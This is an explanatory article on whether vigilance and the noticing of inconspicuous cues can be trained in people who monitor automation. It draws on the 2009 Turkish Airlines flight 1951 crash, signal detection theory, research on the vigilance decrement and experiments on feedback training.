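# Training Vigilance and the Noticing of Inconspicuous Cues in People Who Monitor Automation

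## What monitoring automation demands and how a training effect is measured

Monitoring automation means watching a system that runs by itself and stepping in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight, and so do power station control-room operators, drivers of partly automated cars and, more recently, people who oversee AI agents. Failures are rare, and many begin with an inconspicuous cue, a sign that matters in the situation but does not draw attention through brightness, sound or movement. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied why people miss rare signals. It is harder to determine whether training makes people better at catching them, partly because other changes can easily be mistaken for improvement.

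### The loss of flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots: a captain who was also instructing, a first officer flying under supervision, and a safety pilot observing from behind them. The fullest account is the official investigation report, the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

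The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal reflected from the ground. The left one was faulty and showed a height of minus 8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the faulty altimeter, while the autopilot in use relied on the right one, which worked. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) recounts that the crew had set the autothrottle to hold 160 knots. But when the measured height is under 27 feet and the flaps are out for landing, the autothrottle can switch to "retard flare" mode, which cuts thrust to idle for touchdown. It switched to this mode at about 2,000 feet. The autopilot kept holding the aircraft to the descent path, and had to keep raising the nose as the speed fell.

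About 100 seconds passed between leaving 2,000 feet and the stall warning. The Board listed what the pilots could have seen in that time:

- At about 2 seconds, the word RETARD replaced the speed-holding mode on both pilots' main displays and stayed there.
- At about 60 seconds, the crew extended the flaps fully. Thrust should normally rise at that point, and the thrust levers did not move.
- At about 85 seconds, the nose rose past the usual angle for an approach, from 5 degrees towards 10.
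- At about 90 seconds, the box around the airspeed figure turned amber and began to flash.

Nothing on the cockpit voice recorder indicates that anyone noticed any of it. For the first 75 seconds or so there was little to notice. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the descent path, so the crew wanted to lose height and speed, and idle thrust looked right. After that they had to notice that something had not happened, which the Board considered very difficult. It found the last 25 seconds harder to explain. All three pilots were then busy with a landing checklist that they should have finished earlier. At 500 feet the captain called out the height, which he could have read from the right side of his display. The left side, at the same eye level, showed an airspeed of about 125 knots, 19 below the selected value. According to *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*,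 an entry on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, 37 seconds passed between the last flap selection and the stall warning, with the instruments in full view of three pilots. The warning came at 460 feet, and the crew applied full thrust nine seconds later, too late to recover.

The fault was survivable. It had occurred on the same aircraft on each of the two preceding days, and both times the crew switched off the autothrottle and flew on safely. The pilots' actions do not fully explain the crash. The in-flight manuals had no procedure for the fault, and the pilots' training had not taught them enough about the system to understand the fault's implications. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *2009 airliner crash probe only told half story*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whom the Board had commissioned to analyse the crash, emphasised Boeing's design shortcomings, and the Board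 did not publish his review. Anyone who argues that better training would have saved the aircraft has to account for how poorly the aircraft informed its operators.

### From controlling to supervising

In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described the spread of automation as a shift from active to supervisory control. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on human performance in monitoring, takes up the point, noting that instruments may now do the detecting, but the old problem of human watchfulness returns whenever they malfunction or something unusual happens. A pilot who flies by hand moves the thrust levers and sees the speed change, while a supervisor sets a target speed and then has no reason to touch the controls unless the speed departs from it. Checking the speed, which was part of flying by hand, becomes a separate task that usually finds nothing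 wrong.

Airlines designate one pilot the "pilot flying" and the other the "pilot monitoring". Under American guidance, the pilot monitoring must watch the aircraft's path and energy at all times, call out deviations and intervene if necessary. In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA review, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) doubt that anyone can do this continuously. The same pilot handles the radio, reads the checklists and reprograms the flight computer, and at times these tasks leave no attention for monitoring. They also argue that automation increases the need to monitor, because the pilot must track what the automation is doing as well as what the aircraft is doing. The relevant indications are scattered around the flight deck, and the pilot has to know how each mode behaves to interpret them. They conclude that telling pilots to stay vigilant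 will not work.

The Dutch Safety Board cited British research from 2004 which found that people have more trouble perceiving a malfunction in a system that usually works. Later experiments on complacency are also relevant. But a fault can also become too familiar, as flight 1951 shows. Investigators found 148 instances of false radio height in the aircraft's previous 1,143 flights. During the last approach, the safety pilot said aloud that a radio altimeter had failed. The captain confirmed it, and nobody did anything further. The crew had noticed the cue but did not think through what it meant. SKYbrary suggests that the captain may have been unconcerned because such faults were so regular at the airline.

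### Two abilities under one word

Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean keeping attention on a task for a long time to detect rare, unpredictable signals. The research began with British airborne radar observers, who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines and missed more of them as a patrol went on. The vigilance decrement is this fall in detection, or a slowing of responses, as a watch continues. In the classic laboratory task, an observer does nothing but watch a simple display for a signal the experimenter has described in advance.

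Flight 1951 does not fit this picture well. The decisive period lasted under two minutes, and the pilots were overloaded, not bored. They needed to realize at the right moment that thrust should have increased by now, or to ask what else would be affected if the altimeter had failed. Thinking of the right thing in response to an inconspicuous cue is a different ability from staying attentive for an hour, and a person could be good at one and poor at the other.

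*Vigilance and Control*, by the philosophers Murray and Vargas, gives an account of this second ability, although the paper is about when people deserve blame for forgetting. In one example, Randy promises his friend Al that he will buy bourbon on the way to the office. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing and passes the liquor store because the promise doesn't come to mind, not because he has decided to break it. Murray and Vargas define vigilance as a capacity to become "occurrently aware" of morally or prudentially relevant considerations for acting, meaning to have them actively in mind. This capacity directs people's attention to whatever around them is relevant to what they should do, and lets them take it into account when they decide. Randy has the capacity but fails to exercise it. In another example, Faye, who is out of work and short of money, walks past a shop where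 she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. She could not have been vigilant about the prize because she never had the information.

The crew of flight 1951 were in Faye's position about the autothrottle, since nobody had told them that it relied on the left altimeter. They were in Randy's position about the airspeed, which was displayed in front of them and which any pilot knows to watch on final approach. A course can supply the missing fact about the altimeter in a minute. But a busy pilot already knows that airspeed is important, so getting the pilot to look at it takes a habit or a reminder tied to the right moment. Murray and Vargas make a similar point about ordinary forgetting, which people guard against by committing an intention properly to memory and by arranging cues such as a written note.

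Applied researchers have approached the same ability through what Mumaw and colleagues call the situation model, a person's current picture of what the system is doing and what it should do next. In their account, a skilled pilot usually looks at an instrument already expecting a certain value, and searches for the reason if the reading differs. This explains why only someone who expected the thrust levers to move would notice that they hadn't.

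### Better detection or readier reporting

If people report a larger share of signals after a course, they may have learned to see the signals better, or they may just have become more willing to report one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, separates these two explanations.

The theory treats each event as giving the observer some amount of evidence. Non-signals give amounts scattered around a low average, signals give amounts scattered around a higher one, and the two spreads overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Reporting a real signal is a hit, failing to report one is a miss, and reporting a signal that is not there is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It expresses how well the observer tells signals from non-signals, whatever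 their willingness to say "signal". The response criterion, c, expresses how much evidence the observer requires before reporting, and a higher value means more caution. Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 5% becomes −1.645. The formulas follow from placing the non-signal average at 0, the signal average at d′ and the threshold at k. The false-alarm rate is the part of the non-signal curve above k, so z(false alarms) is −k. The hit rate is the part of the signal curve above k, so z(hits) is d′ − k. Subtracting z(false alarms) from z(hits) gives d′. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing its sign gives k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the averages. These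 formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, which is only approximately true of real data.

An observer might meet 20 signals and 400 other events in each half-hour of a watch. In an early half-hour, the observer detects 16 signals and raises 20 false alarms. In a later one, the observer detects only 13 signals. The interpretation of this drop depends on how many false alarms the observer raises in the later half-hour.

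| Point in the watch | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% (16 of 20) | 5% (20 of 400) | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, false alarms also down | 65% (13 of 20) | 2% (8 of 400) | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Later, false alarms unchanged | 65% (13 of 20) | 5% (20 of 400) | 2.03 | 0.63 |

If false alarms have dropped to 8, sensitivity has barely changed and the criterion has doubled. The observer can still tell signals from non-signals almost as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting one. If there are still 20 false alarms, the observer has become more cautious and has also lost sensitivity. Hits alone would show the same decline in both cases. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, which measures caution with a related index called β, attributes the decrement in many experiments more to growing caution than to failing perception.

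The same arithmetic applies to training. If a course only lowers c from 0.63 to 0.20 for the observer in the last row, hits rise from 65% to 79%, but false alarms also rise from 5% to 11%. Because d′ stays at 2.03, the observer has become more willing to report a signal without getting better at perceiving one. That change might still be worthwhile in a cockpit, where a needless call of "airspeed" takes a moment and a missing one can lead to the loss of the aircraft. At a security checkpoint, doubling the number of needless bag searches is a real expense.

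Rare signals also make estimates imprecise. The drop from 16 hits to 13 in the example is only slightly larger than one standard error, so for a single observer it could easily be chance, and a convincing study needs many observers or many sessions. The formula also fails when an observer has no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity, and researchers then have to apply a correction. Much real monitoring can't be divided into countable events. For example, nobody can say how many non-signals the crew of flight 1951 correctly ignored. Studies in cockpits and simulators therefore tend to rely on other measures, such as callouts, answers to questions about the current situation, or instructors' ratings of how a crew handled a planned surprise.

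### What counts as evidence of training

On any measure, a better score after a course proves little by itself, because people often do better on a second test from having taken the first. They can also do worse, through boredom or familiarity. A control group that takes both tests without the special training shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. In a European study of airline crews that Mumaw and colleagues review, the trained crews did better than the control crews on pre-flight briefings because the control crews' briefings had got worse. Comparing the trained crews only with their own earlier scores would have missed that. Ideally, the control group also spends the same amount of time on ordinary training, so that extra practice cannot explain the difference.

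The test should also take place without the training aids. In one project from the same review, an experimenter used cues to teach people to follow an expert pilot's pattern of looking from instrument to instrument. The trainees did not control the aircraft any better, and they stopped following the pattern when the cues went away. Transfer is improvement that persists when the aids are gone or the task changes. Changing the task is the harder test, and it is the relevant one for monitoring because a real failure will probably not resemble the one in the simulator.

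Retention is improvement that lasts over time, and it can differ from the result measured right after training. In another experiment from the review, Froger and colleagues trained people not to look at one display for more than two seconds at a time. For one group, the display disappeared when the time was up. Right after training, when the display no longer disappeared, this group and the control group broke the rule about equally often. A day later, the first group broke it less often than the control group. Testing only on the first day would have shown no benefit. Even so, a day is much shorter than the months or years that can separate real malfunctions.

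Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959 a way of ranking such evidence by how close it comes to what an employer wants. Mumaw and colleagues use his four levels as follows:

1. The trainees' opinion of the course, such as how useful they expect it to be.
2. Learning within the course, typically as a written test measures it.
3. Behaviour at work, including behaviour in a realistic simulator.
4. Results for the organisation, such as fewer safety violations or lower costs.

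A good result at one level does not guarantee one at the next, and even within a level the result can depend on the measure chosen. In 2011, Potter taught 11 helicopter pilots to call out as they came within 500, 200 and 100 feet of a target altitude, and compared them with 11 who had no such training. In the simulator, the trained pilots made more of the calls, but there was no detectable difference in how often or by how much the two groups overshot or missed their altitudes. With groups this small, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

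Evidence at the fourth level is scarce. The best example that Mumaw and colleagues found comes from a regional airline, where one fleet received new training in crew coordination and rewritten cockpit procedures, while another continued with the standard course. After a year, crews in the first fleet did better on several items in routine checks. The effects of the training and the procedures can't be separated, and the two fleets may have differed in other ways.

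Accidents are too rare to be used to measure the effect of training. Between 1999 and 2008, Boeing received only 12 reports, from all the airlines flying that generation of 737, of a false radio height triggering the retard flare mode. That is too few for any airline to compare trained and untrained crews. Less serious precursors provide more data. An American industry safety team searched flight data and found numerous flights in which the crew recovered from a brief loss of margin, such as a momentary stall warning.

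## Why detection declines during a watch and whether practice can prevent it

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem of British radar observers, and designed a simple task as monotonous as their watch. For two hours, observers watched a thin line move around a white background like the hand of a clock, and had to report its occasional double jumps. According to the 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, detections fell steeply in the first half-hour and more gradually after that.

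Other laboratories found the same decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The Vigilance Decrement*, reproduce three early detection curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, which always appeared in a known place. In one laboratory, observers detected nearly 85% of the signals at the start and near 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to a little above 50%.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or abolished the decline, while urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1958 Jenkins found that even a 30-second interruption every five minutes made a marked difference. So observers can recover quickly, but apparently not by resolving to try harder. Any proposal to train vigilance has to account for both findings.

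### Seeing less or reporting less

The first studies of whether the decline came from falling sensitivity or a rising criterion had conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory showed observers a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked them to pick out slightly brighter ones. Sensitivity held steady through the watch, but it fell when Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked observers to spot brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand.

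In 1979, Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. His listeners heard a sound either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could detect from that sound alone. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. Listeners grew more cautious in all four conditions, but they lost sensitivity only when they had to make comparisons with memory at the faster rate.

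In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions, and found the loss to be much more common than that, with some loss in the great majority of conditions. For each condition they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of the random variation in scores. The average result was 0.73 and the median 0.55. The size of the loss depended heavily on the task. When observers compared a physical quality such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at 60 events a minute, a rate far higher than most people who supervise automation face.

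A later objection is that much of this loss may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity. Many observers in vigilance experiments raise almost no false alarms, so their false-alarm rate can hardly fall further as they grow more cautious. Suppose an observer meets 100 non-signals in each half of a watch and raises no false alarm in either. A common correction replaces each zero with half a false alarm, a rate of 0.5%. If hits fall from 84% to 69%, the calculated d′ falls from 3.6 to 3.1, an apparent loss of sensitivity. But an observer with a constant d′ of 4.0 whose criterion rose from 1.0 to 1.5 would have the same hit rates, and would most likely raise no false alarms in either half.

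Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this possibility in 2016. Their observers watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, and these lures drew many false alarms. When the researchers analysed only the targets and lures, observers became more cautious over time but did not lose sensitivity. The researchers did find a loss of sensitivity when they included the easy words as well.

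Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity to signals really falls during a watch. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani compared early and late performance across signals of different strengths. They found that observers became less sensitive and more cautious, and had more lapses, in which they failed to respond at all. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a much larger set of data and found evidence of lapses where the earlier analysis had suggested lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact of rare false alarms or of lapses, but that there are no good grounds for rejecting the loss in every task. They want a new comparison like the one See and colleagues made, using methods that avoid the artefact. Until then, the average of 0.73 is better read as an upper estimate of how much perception itself deteriorates.

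### Explanations and the training they imply

The best-known explanation is that attention draws on a limited supply, which continuous use runs down faster than it can recover. This fits several experiments in which detection declined more steeply in more demanding tasks, and one in which sleep loss made the decline worse. If the explanation is right, training should make each judgement less effortful, for instance by giving people enough practice with the signal to recognise it without deliberate comparison. However, researchers seldom say what the supply consists of. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes the explanation as the most popular account but "at best a qualitative and vague model". The explanation also has difficulty accounting for the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, which gave observers little time to replenish the supply.

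A rival explanation is that observers withdraw their attention because the task is dull. Robertson and colleagues argued in 1997 that repetition leads to thoughtless, routine responding. Others add that observers turn their attention to their own thoughts, and in one study people reported more such thoughts as the task went on. According to a later version, which Thomson and colleagues call resource control, the supply of attention stays constant and the mind wanders by default, but the control that holds attention on the task weakens over time. On this account, training should teach people to notice that their mind has drifted and bring it back, which is one aim of meditation.

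In the opportunity-cost model, which Kurzban and colleagues put forward in 2013, the withdrawal is a kind of choice: people weigh, perhaps without being aware of it, what they gain by continuing against what else they could be doing. On this view, a bored observer already has the necessary skill, and a reason to care would help more than a training course. Rewards do improve performance during a watch, but the improvement was short-lived in the experiment that *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites.

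In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested whether detection declines because sustained attention takes effort or because people become thoughtless. They asked 64 students to act as inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a "part" made up of a large dot with a smaller one on either side appeared for a fifth of a second. In a good part, both small dots were 1 cm from the centre. In the 5% of parts that were damaged, one small dot was 1.5 cm away. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed it for every good part and held back for damaged ones, a task Robertson's group had designed to encourage thoughtless responding.

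Those students did not find the work easier, as they should have if the routine had switched off their attention. Detections declined in both groups, more steeply in the group that pressed only for damaged parts. Half of each group rated their workload afterwards, and the two averages were almost identical, near the top of a 100-point scale. The remaining students answered a questionnaire about stress. Both groups were more distressed and less engaged than the questionnaire's norms for the general population, and they worried more about their performance after the watch than before.

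These results count against the idea that observers stop trying. They are weaker evidence that a supply has run out, because nobody measured one, and someone struggling to concentrate on a boring task might give the same ratings. The comparison task, sorting playing cards by suit, produced much lower ratings but lasted only four minutes, so the shorter session may explain some of the difference.

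Another explanation is based on the observer's expectations. Deese suggested in 1955 that observers keep a running average of how often signals have come and use it to predict what comes next. Craig later argued that observers overestimate the number of signals at the start of a watch, then gradually reduce their reports to match the actual number. His 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this as a major reason observers grow more cautious. Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 experiment is also consistent with the role of expectations. They varied the share of signals from 2% to 36%, and observers made more hits and more false alarms when signals were more common.

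Suppose one event in ten is a signal during practice but only one in fifty during the real watch. Trainees will start the watch reporting too readily and then adjust, and their detections will fall. Practising at the true rate might reduce this decline, but only by making trainees cautious from the first minute, and they would detect no more signals in total. Keeping detections high would require keeping trainees expecting frequent signals, for example by adding artificial ones during the watch.

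Researchers have not settled on one of these explanations. Klein and Feltmate think each is partly right and that several processes operate at once, in a mix that varies with the situation. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, also regard overload, boredom and the weighing of costs as compatible. Some researchers place overload and boredom at opposite ends of one scale, with the best performance in between. One experiment found a pronounced decline under low and high mental load but none at an intermediate level, although a later experiment did not reproduce the pattern. Because the mix of causes may vary, a training programme that addresses only one of them may work in some control rooms but not others.

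### The decline among people who monitor automation

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds that drivers of automated cars consistently detect fewer critical events as time goes on, even in realistic settings. In 2018, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in which the car drove itself. They detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive progressed. This evidence suggests that Hancock is wrong to argue that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a tedious watch on people who have no stake in it.

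The same review cites military surveillance as another example. In one two-hour simulation, 131 students at the University of Central Florida each supervised four drones after about an hour's training. Software proposed an answer for each drone image, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to accept or overrule it. Students counted green diamonds among other shapes in the easier task, and in the harder one they checked whether the software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly tanks in dimensions and gun barrel length. The software was right 60% of the time for some students and about 87% for the rest.

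Students with the less reliable software checked tanks with roughly steady accuracy for the first 45 minutes, then got worse over the next hour. Fifteen minutes before the end, the drop from their starting level had reached an effect size of about 2, which is very large. They recovered completely in the final 15 minutes, when they probably knew the session was nearly over because they could follow the drones' progress on a map. Recovery without rest suggests that they could still do the task but had been putting in less effort. With the more reliable software, the decline was smaller and briefer. In both groups, accuracy declined less for counting diamonds than for checking tanks. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so a few difficult ones could have exaggerated the changes in accuracy.

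Two other results complicate the usual account. First, the students rated their workload at 40 out of 100 with the less reliable software and 32 with the more reliable version, far below the ratings in the factory experiment, so detection can decline even when the work does not feel hard. Second, the students did not trust the software more as they tired. On the tank images, they accepted its proposals less and less often, and towards the end less often than its accuracy warranted.

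The decline does not appear in some other settings. In one study, readers of mammograms showed no loss of sensitivity over time. For *Vigilance Impossible*, Casner and Schooler observed airline pilots during routine cockpit monitoring and found that they did not get worse during long watches. The pilots missed things when other tasks interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered, often when this did little harm but sometimes when it caused misses. Pilots who divide a flight among many short tasks get the breaks that Mackworth's observers lacked, but they are also interrupted. A course that only trained pilots to concentrate for longer would therefore not address interruptions, the most common cause of their misses.

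### What practice changes

Practice can raise the level at which people detect signals, or it can slow the decline, and studies often report one as if it were the other. If untrained observers went from detecting 70% of signals to 50% over a watch, and trained observers went from 90% to 70%, the decline would be just as large after training, but the trained observers would end where the untrained ones began. An employer would be glad of that result, though a psychologist testing whether training prevents the decline would record it as a failure.

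There is reasonable evidence that practice improves detection. Klein and Feltmate recount that a participant at a 1961 symposium reported that practice from one day to the next increased correct detections and reduced false ones. The participant supposed that observers had become stricter. Broadbent pointed out that strictness alone would have lowered both, so the observers must have become better at telling signals from non-signals. He expected the decline within a watch to have a different cause, a shifting criterion. If he was right, practice could improve sensitivity considerably without reducing the decline.

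Later experiments generally show that detection still declines after modest practice. Grier's students had eight minutes of practice with a recorded voice announcing hits and misses, and they had to detect at least 75% of the signals to stay in the study. Parasuraman's listeners also practised first. Feltmate, Hurst and Klein gave each participant four full-length runs of an attention test and still measured a small loss of sensitivity with time on task, from about 0.905 to 0.886 on an index where 1 is perfect. Rare false alarms may have inflated this loss. None of these experiments compared practised with unpractised observers over the same watch, so they cannot show whether practice made the decline gentler.

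Practice without feedback is also limited because observers who miss a signal usually have no way of knowing they missed it. With repetition, they gain experience with non-signals and the signals they already catch, but learn little about the ones they overlook, which is why trainers add knowledge of results.

Rann and Almor point out that people often improve early in a demanding task, and that this improvement can mask, delay or offset a loss of attention. Steady performance may therefore reflect both learning and declining attention. Their two experiments, with 123 people in total, combined a detection task with a simulated driving task for about 12 minutes. Participants practised the detection task alone beforehand, to make early learning less likely to obscure the decline. The experiments still found declines, which began at different times for different measures and depended on how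 fast the targets came.

The most promising kind of practice is meant to make detection automatic, so that the target seems to stand out without a deliberate search. People acquire automatic detection through long practice in which the same items are always targets and never distractors. If an item is a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, they have to keep deliberately comparing each item with what they are looking for, however long they practise. When Fisk and Schneider tested this kind of practice in 1981, they found a marked decline over a watch with effortful search and little decline once detection had become automatic. The depletion account implies this result, because a judgement that takes little effort should use up little of the supply.

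The method depends on the signal always meaning the same thing, which limits its use in supervising automation. On flight 1951, the amber flashing box around the airspeed was a consistent signal, and a pilot could in principle practise responding to it until the response became automatic. But idle thrust levers and the word RETARD are both normal at other times in a flight, so repetition cannot make either one a danger sign by itself.

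### The case that vigilance cannot be trained

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, make the most ambitious argument against training. They argue that perfect vigilance, an uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings, is impossible for humans, regardless of willpower or instruction. Their case rests partly on how the brain works. Attention rises and falls several times a second. The brain chemistry that supports focused attention fluctuates, some nerve cells need time to recover, and the networks active during mind-wandering also serve memory and problem-solving. Even keeping a goal in mind may require brief shifts of attention to refresh it. In sleep research, lapses and momentary sleep become more frequent the longer a person stays on a task.

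Sharpe and Tyndall also consider people who seem to escape these limits. Elite soldiers have stayed vigilant for longer than usual, experienced meditators report long periods of focus, and people absorbed in a demanding activity can work for hours without noticeable decline. Modafinil and similar drugs also help, as does training with live feedback on brain activity. Sharpe and Tyndall argue that even these people show fluctuations and lapses on close examination, and that they manage a limited capacity well without removing the limit. They cite lifeguards, who within ten minutes became markedly worse at spotting drowning swimmers, whatever their experience. In a University of Chichester announcement, Sharpe said, "The solution isn't training harder or focusing more intensely." He and Tyndall recommend redesigning the work, with automation that adapts to the operator's state.

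Comparisons with other animals lend some support to a biological limit on vigilance. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders' detection rate fell from 57% to 40% of targets over about 12 minutes. Humans showed a milder decline, and caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Dolphins kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours without a break, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time rather than because they were better trained.

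But training can be worthwhile even if it can't make vigilance perfect. Pulses several times a second are present from the first minute, so they cannot by themselves explain why people do worse after thirty minutes. They also matter little when a cue stays visible for many seconds, as most of those in flight 1951 did. In their 2025 paper, Sharpe and Tyndall use research on soldiers to show that intensive training extended vigilance beyond typical limits, while in *Designing for human attention*, a shorter article for general readers, they use the same research to show that training cannot extend it indefinitely. Both can be true, but the first is more useful to someone planning a course. In the shorter article, they also acknowledge that experience brings "substantial benefits" and that some training in attention and mental control has helped.

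By 2026 Sharpe had softened the claim. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) call it an open empirical question whether attention has hard limits, and suggest that the reality is probably graded and dependent on context. They remain sceptical of training meant to extend vigilance. Their main evidence is a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding studies, which found declines within 5 to 15 minutes. In many of the studies, time on task accounted for over 70% of the variation, as measured by partial eta squared. That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because in a repeated-measures experiment partial eta squared leaves out stable differences between people, including any that come from training.

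SKYbrary's *Vigilance in ATM* (2022), a page for air traffic controllers and their managers, states, "Vigilance is not a skill; you cannot learn to be vigilant." It treats vigilance as a result of circumstances such as workload and fatigue, which controllers can only partly influence, and adds that people are poor judges of their own decline. It therefore advises colleagues to watch one another, and managers to provide breaks and to split or combine sectors of airspace to keep the workload moderate. Yet it also says that being "well trained and informed" helps people stay vigilant longer, and it recommends training controllers for long quiet periods and sudden changes in traffic. It offers no experiment to support its claim that vigilance cannot be learned. Another note on the same site, *Attention and Vigilance (OGHFA BN)*, argues that people can be vigilant because they can control their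 attention.

This case is strongest on how long anyone can keep watching before lapses multiply. The evidence there favours breaks and rotation over instruction, and Mackworth's failure to help observers by urging them on is consistent with this. The biological argument barely applies to detection skill, meaning how well a person searches for a signal and recognises it while attending. Sharpe's own research on lifeguards illustrates the difference. Eye-tracking showed that experienced lifeguards kept searching efficiently during a watch, while novices looked at fewer places and lingered longer on each as time went on. Experience did not eliminate the decline in spotting drowning swimmers, but it was associated with better searching throughout.

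Rotation, adaptive automation and monitoring of the operator's state have not been directly compared with attempts to improve the operator's own capacity. Sharpe and colleagues call for trials that do this in realistic simulations.

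## Training detection with feedback on hits, misses and false alarms

Knowledge of results is feedback to a trainee on whether each response was a hit, a miss or a false alarm. In *Training for vigilance*, Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006) describe it as the traditional way to train people for vigilance.

### A training watch and a test watch

The standard experiment uses two groups and two watches:

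1. Everyone learns what a signal looks like and practises for a few minutes.
2. In the training watch, a recorded voice or a message on the screen tells one group "correct", "miss" or "false alarm" as each outcome occurs. The control group does the same watch without this information. In some experiments it hears the word "saved" after each response, so that both groups hear a voice.
3. Both groups do a test watch without feedback.
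4. The experimenter compares the two groups' scores on the test watch.

Feedback can help people while they are getting it without teaching them anything, because a voice that speaks every minute or so breaks the monotony, much as the telephone call did for Mackworth's observers. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review written for Sandia National Laboratories, cites an experiment in which people spent 40 minutes looking for aircraft on collision courses on a simulated air traffic display. Those who received feedback detected more collisions overall, and their performance declined less steeply. However, the experimenters measured this benefit while people were still receiving feedback, so the result does not show that they had learned anything they could use without it.

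Earl Wiener studied the transfer of feedback training in 1963, and in 1969 he and Attwood tested a device for self-training. According to See, trainees watched a voltmeter needle that swung by 20 degrees about 50 times a minute, and had to report occasional swings of 30 degrees. In three 50-minute sessions, they could choose how often signals came, ask for feedback, ask for a warning before each signal, or switch off every aid and test themselves. A control group practised without aids for three sessions of the same length. In a standard 50-minute watch afterwards, the trainees who had used the device detected far more signals than the control group and raised no more false alarms.

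This is good evidence that the training improved detection, because hits rose without extra false alarms and the control group had practised for just as long. But the device combined feedback, warnings, self-testing and a free choice among them, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

### What each kind of feedback changes

An observer told only about hits can work out the false alarms, because any response not followed by "correct" must have been wrong. An observer told only about false alarms can work out the hits in the same way, but neither observer learns about missed signals. An observer told only about misses learns which signals went unreported, but not whether any report was right.

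In 1985 Dittmar, Warm and Dember tested feedback on hits, misses and false alarms separately. Their observers watched for a vertical line slightly longer than usual, and a tone gave the feedback. Observers who received feedback on either hits or false alarms became more sensitive, and their performance declined less during the watch. Feedback on misses had neither benefit. The researchers reasoned that people who have just responded can connect the tone with the line they responded to, whereas people who have missed a line have noticed nothing to connect it with.

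Szalma and colleagues repeated the comparison with 110 students, in five groups of 22, and a display more like those in process control. Four points on a cross represented the temperature, the pressure and the flows into and out of a vat of chemicals, and lines joined the points into a shape. Normal readings produced a square or a kite. When temperature and pressure had both risen and the two flows differed, the shape was neither, which was the signal to respond. Thirty shapes appeared each minute, for half a second each, and two of them were signals. The watch lasted 30 minutes.

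Of the students' false-alarm scores, 37% were zero, which makes d′ and c unreliable. The researchers therefore measured sensitivity with A′, an index on which 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect.

| Feedback on | What the observer can learn | Sensitivity (A′), against 0.81 without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | Whether each report was right | Higher, at 0.89 |
| False alarms | Whether each report was right | No reliable difference |
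| Misses | Which signals went unreported | No reliable difference |
| All three | Both of these | Higher, at 0.92 |

The data do not support announcing only hits during training, because the four feedback groups did not differ reliably from one another, and groups of 22 are too small to reveal a moderate difference. The groups also heard different amounts of feedback. A student who detected 80% of the 60 signals in the watch would hear "correct" 48 times in the hits group but "miss" only 12 times in the misses group. A careful student in the false-alarms group might hear nothing for several minutes.

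Feedback on all three outcomes also made students more cautious. They averaged 0.91 on an index of caution from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 for students without feedback. Their engagement with the task also fell less, although distress rose across the experiment as a whole. Pessimistic students detected signals just as well as the others, but feedback on false alarms relieved distress only among the least pessimistic. Szalma and colleagues conclude that training may work best with all three kinds of feedback together. However, their experiment could not test whether the training transfers, because it had no test watch, or whether it protects against the vigilance decrement, because sensitivity did not decline in any group.

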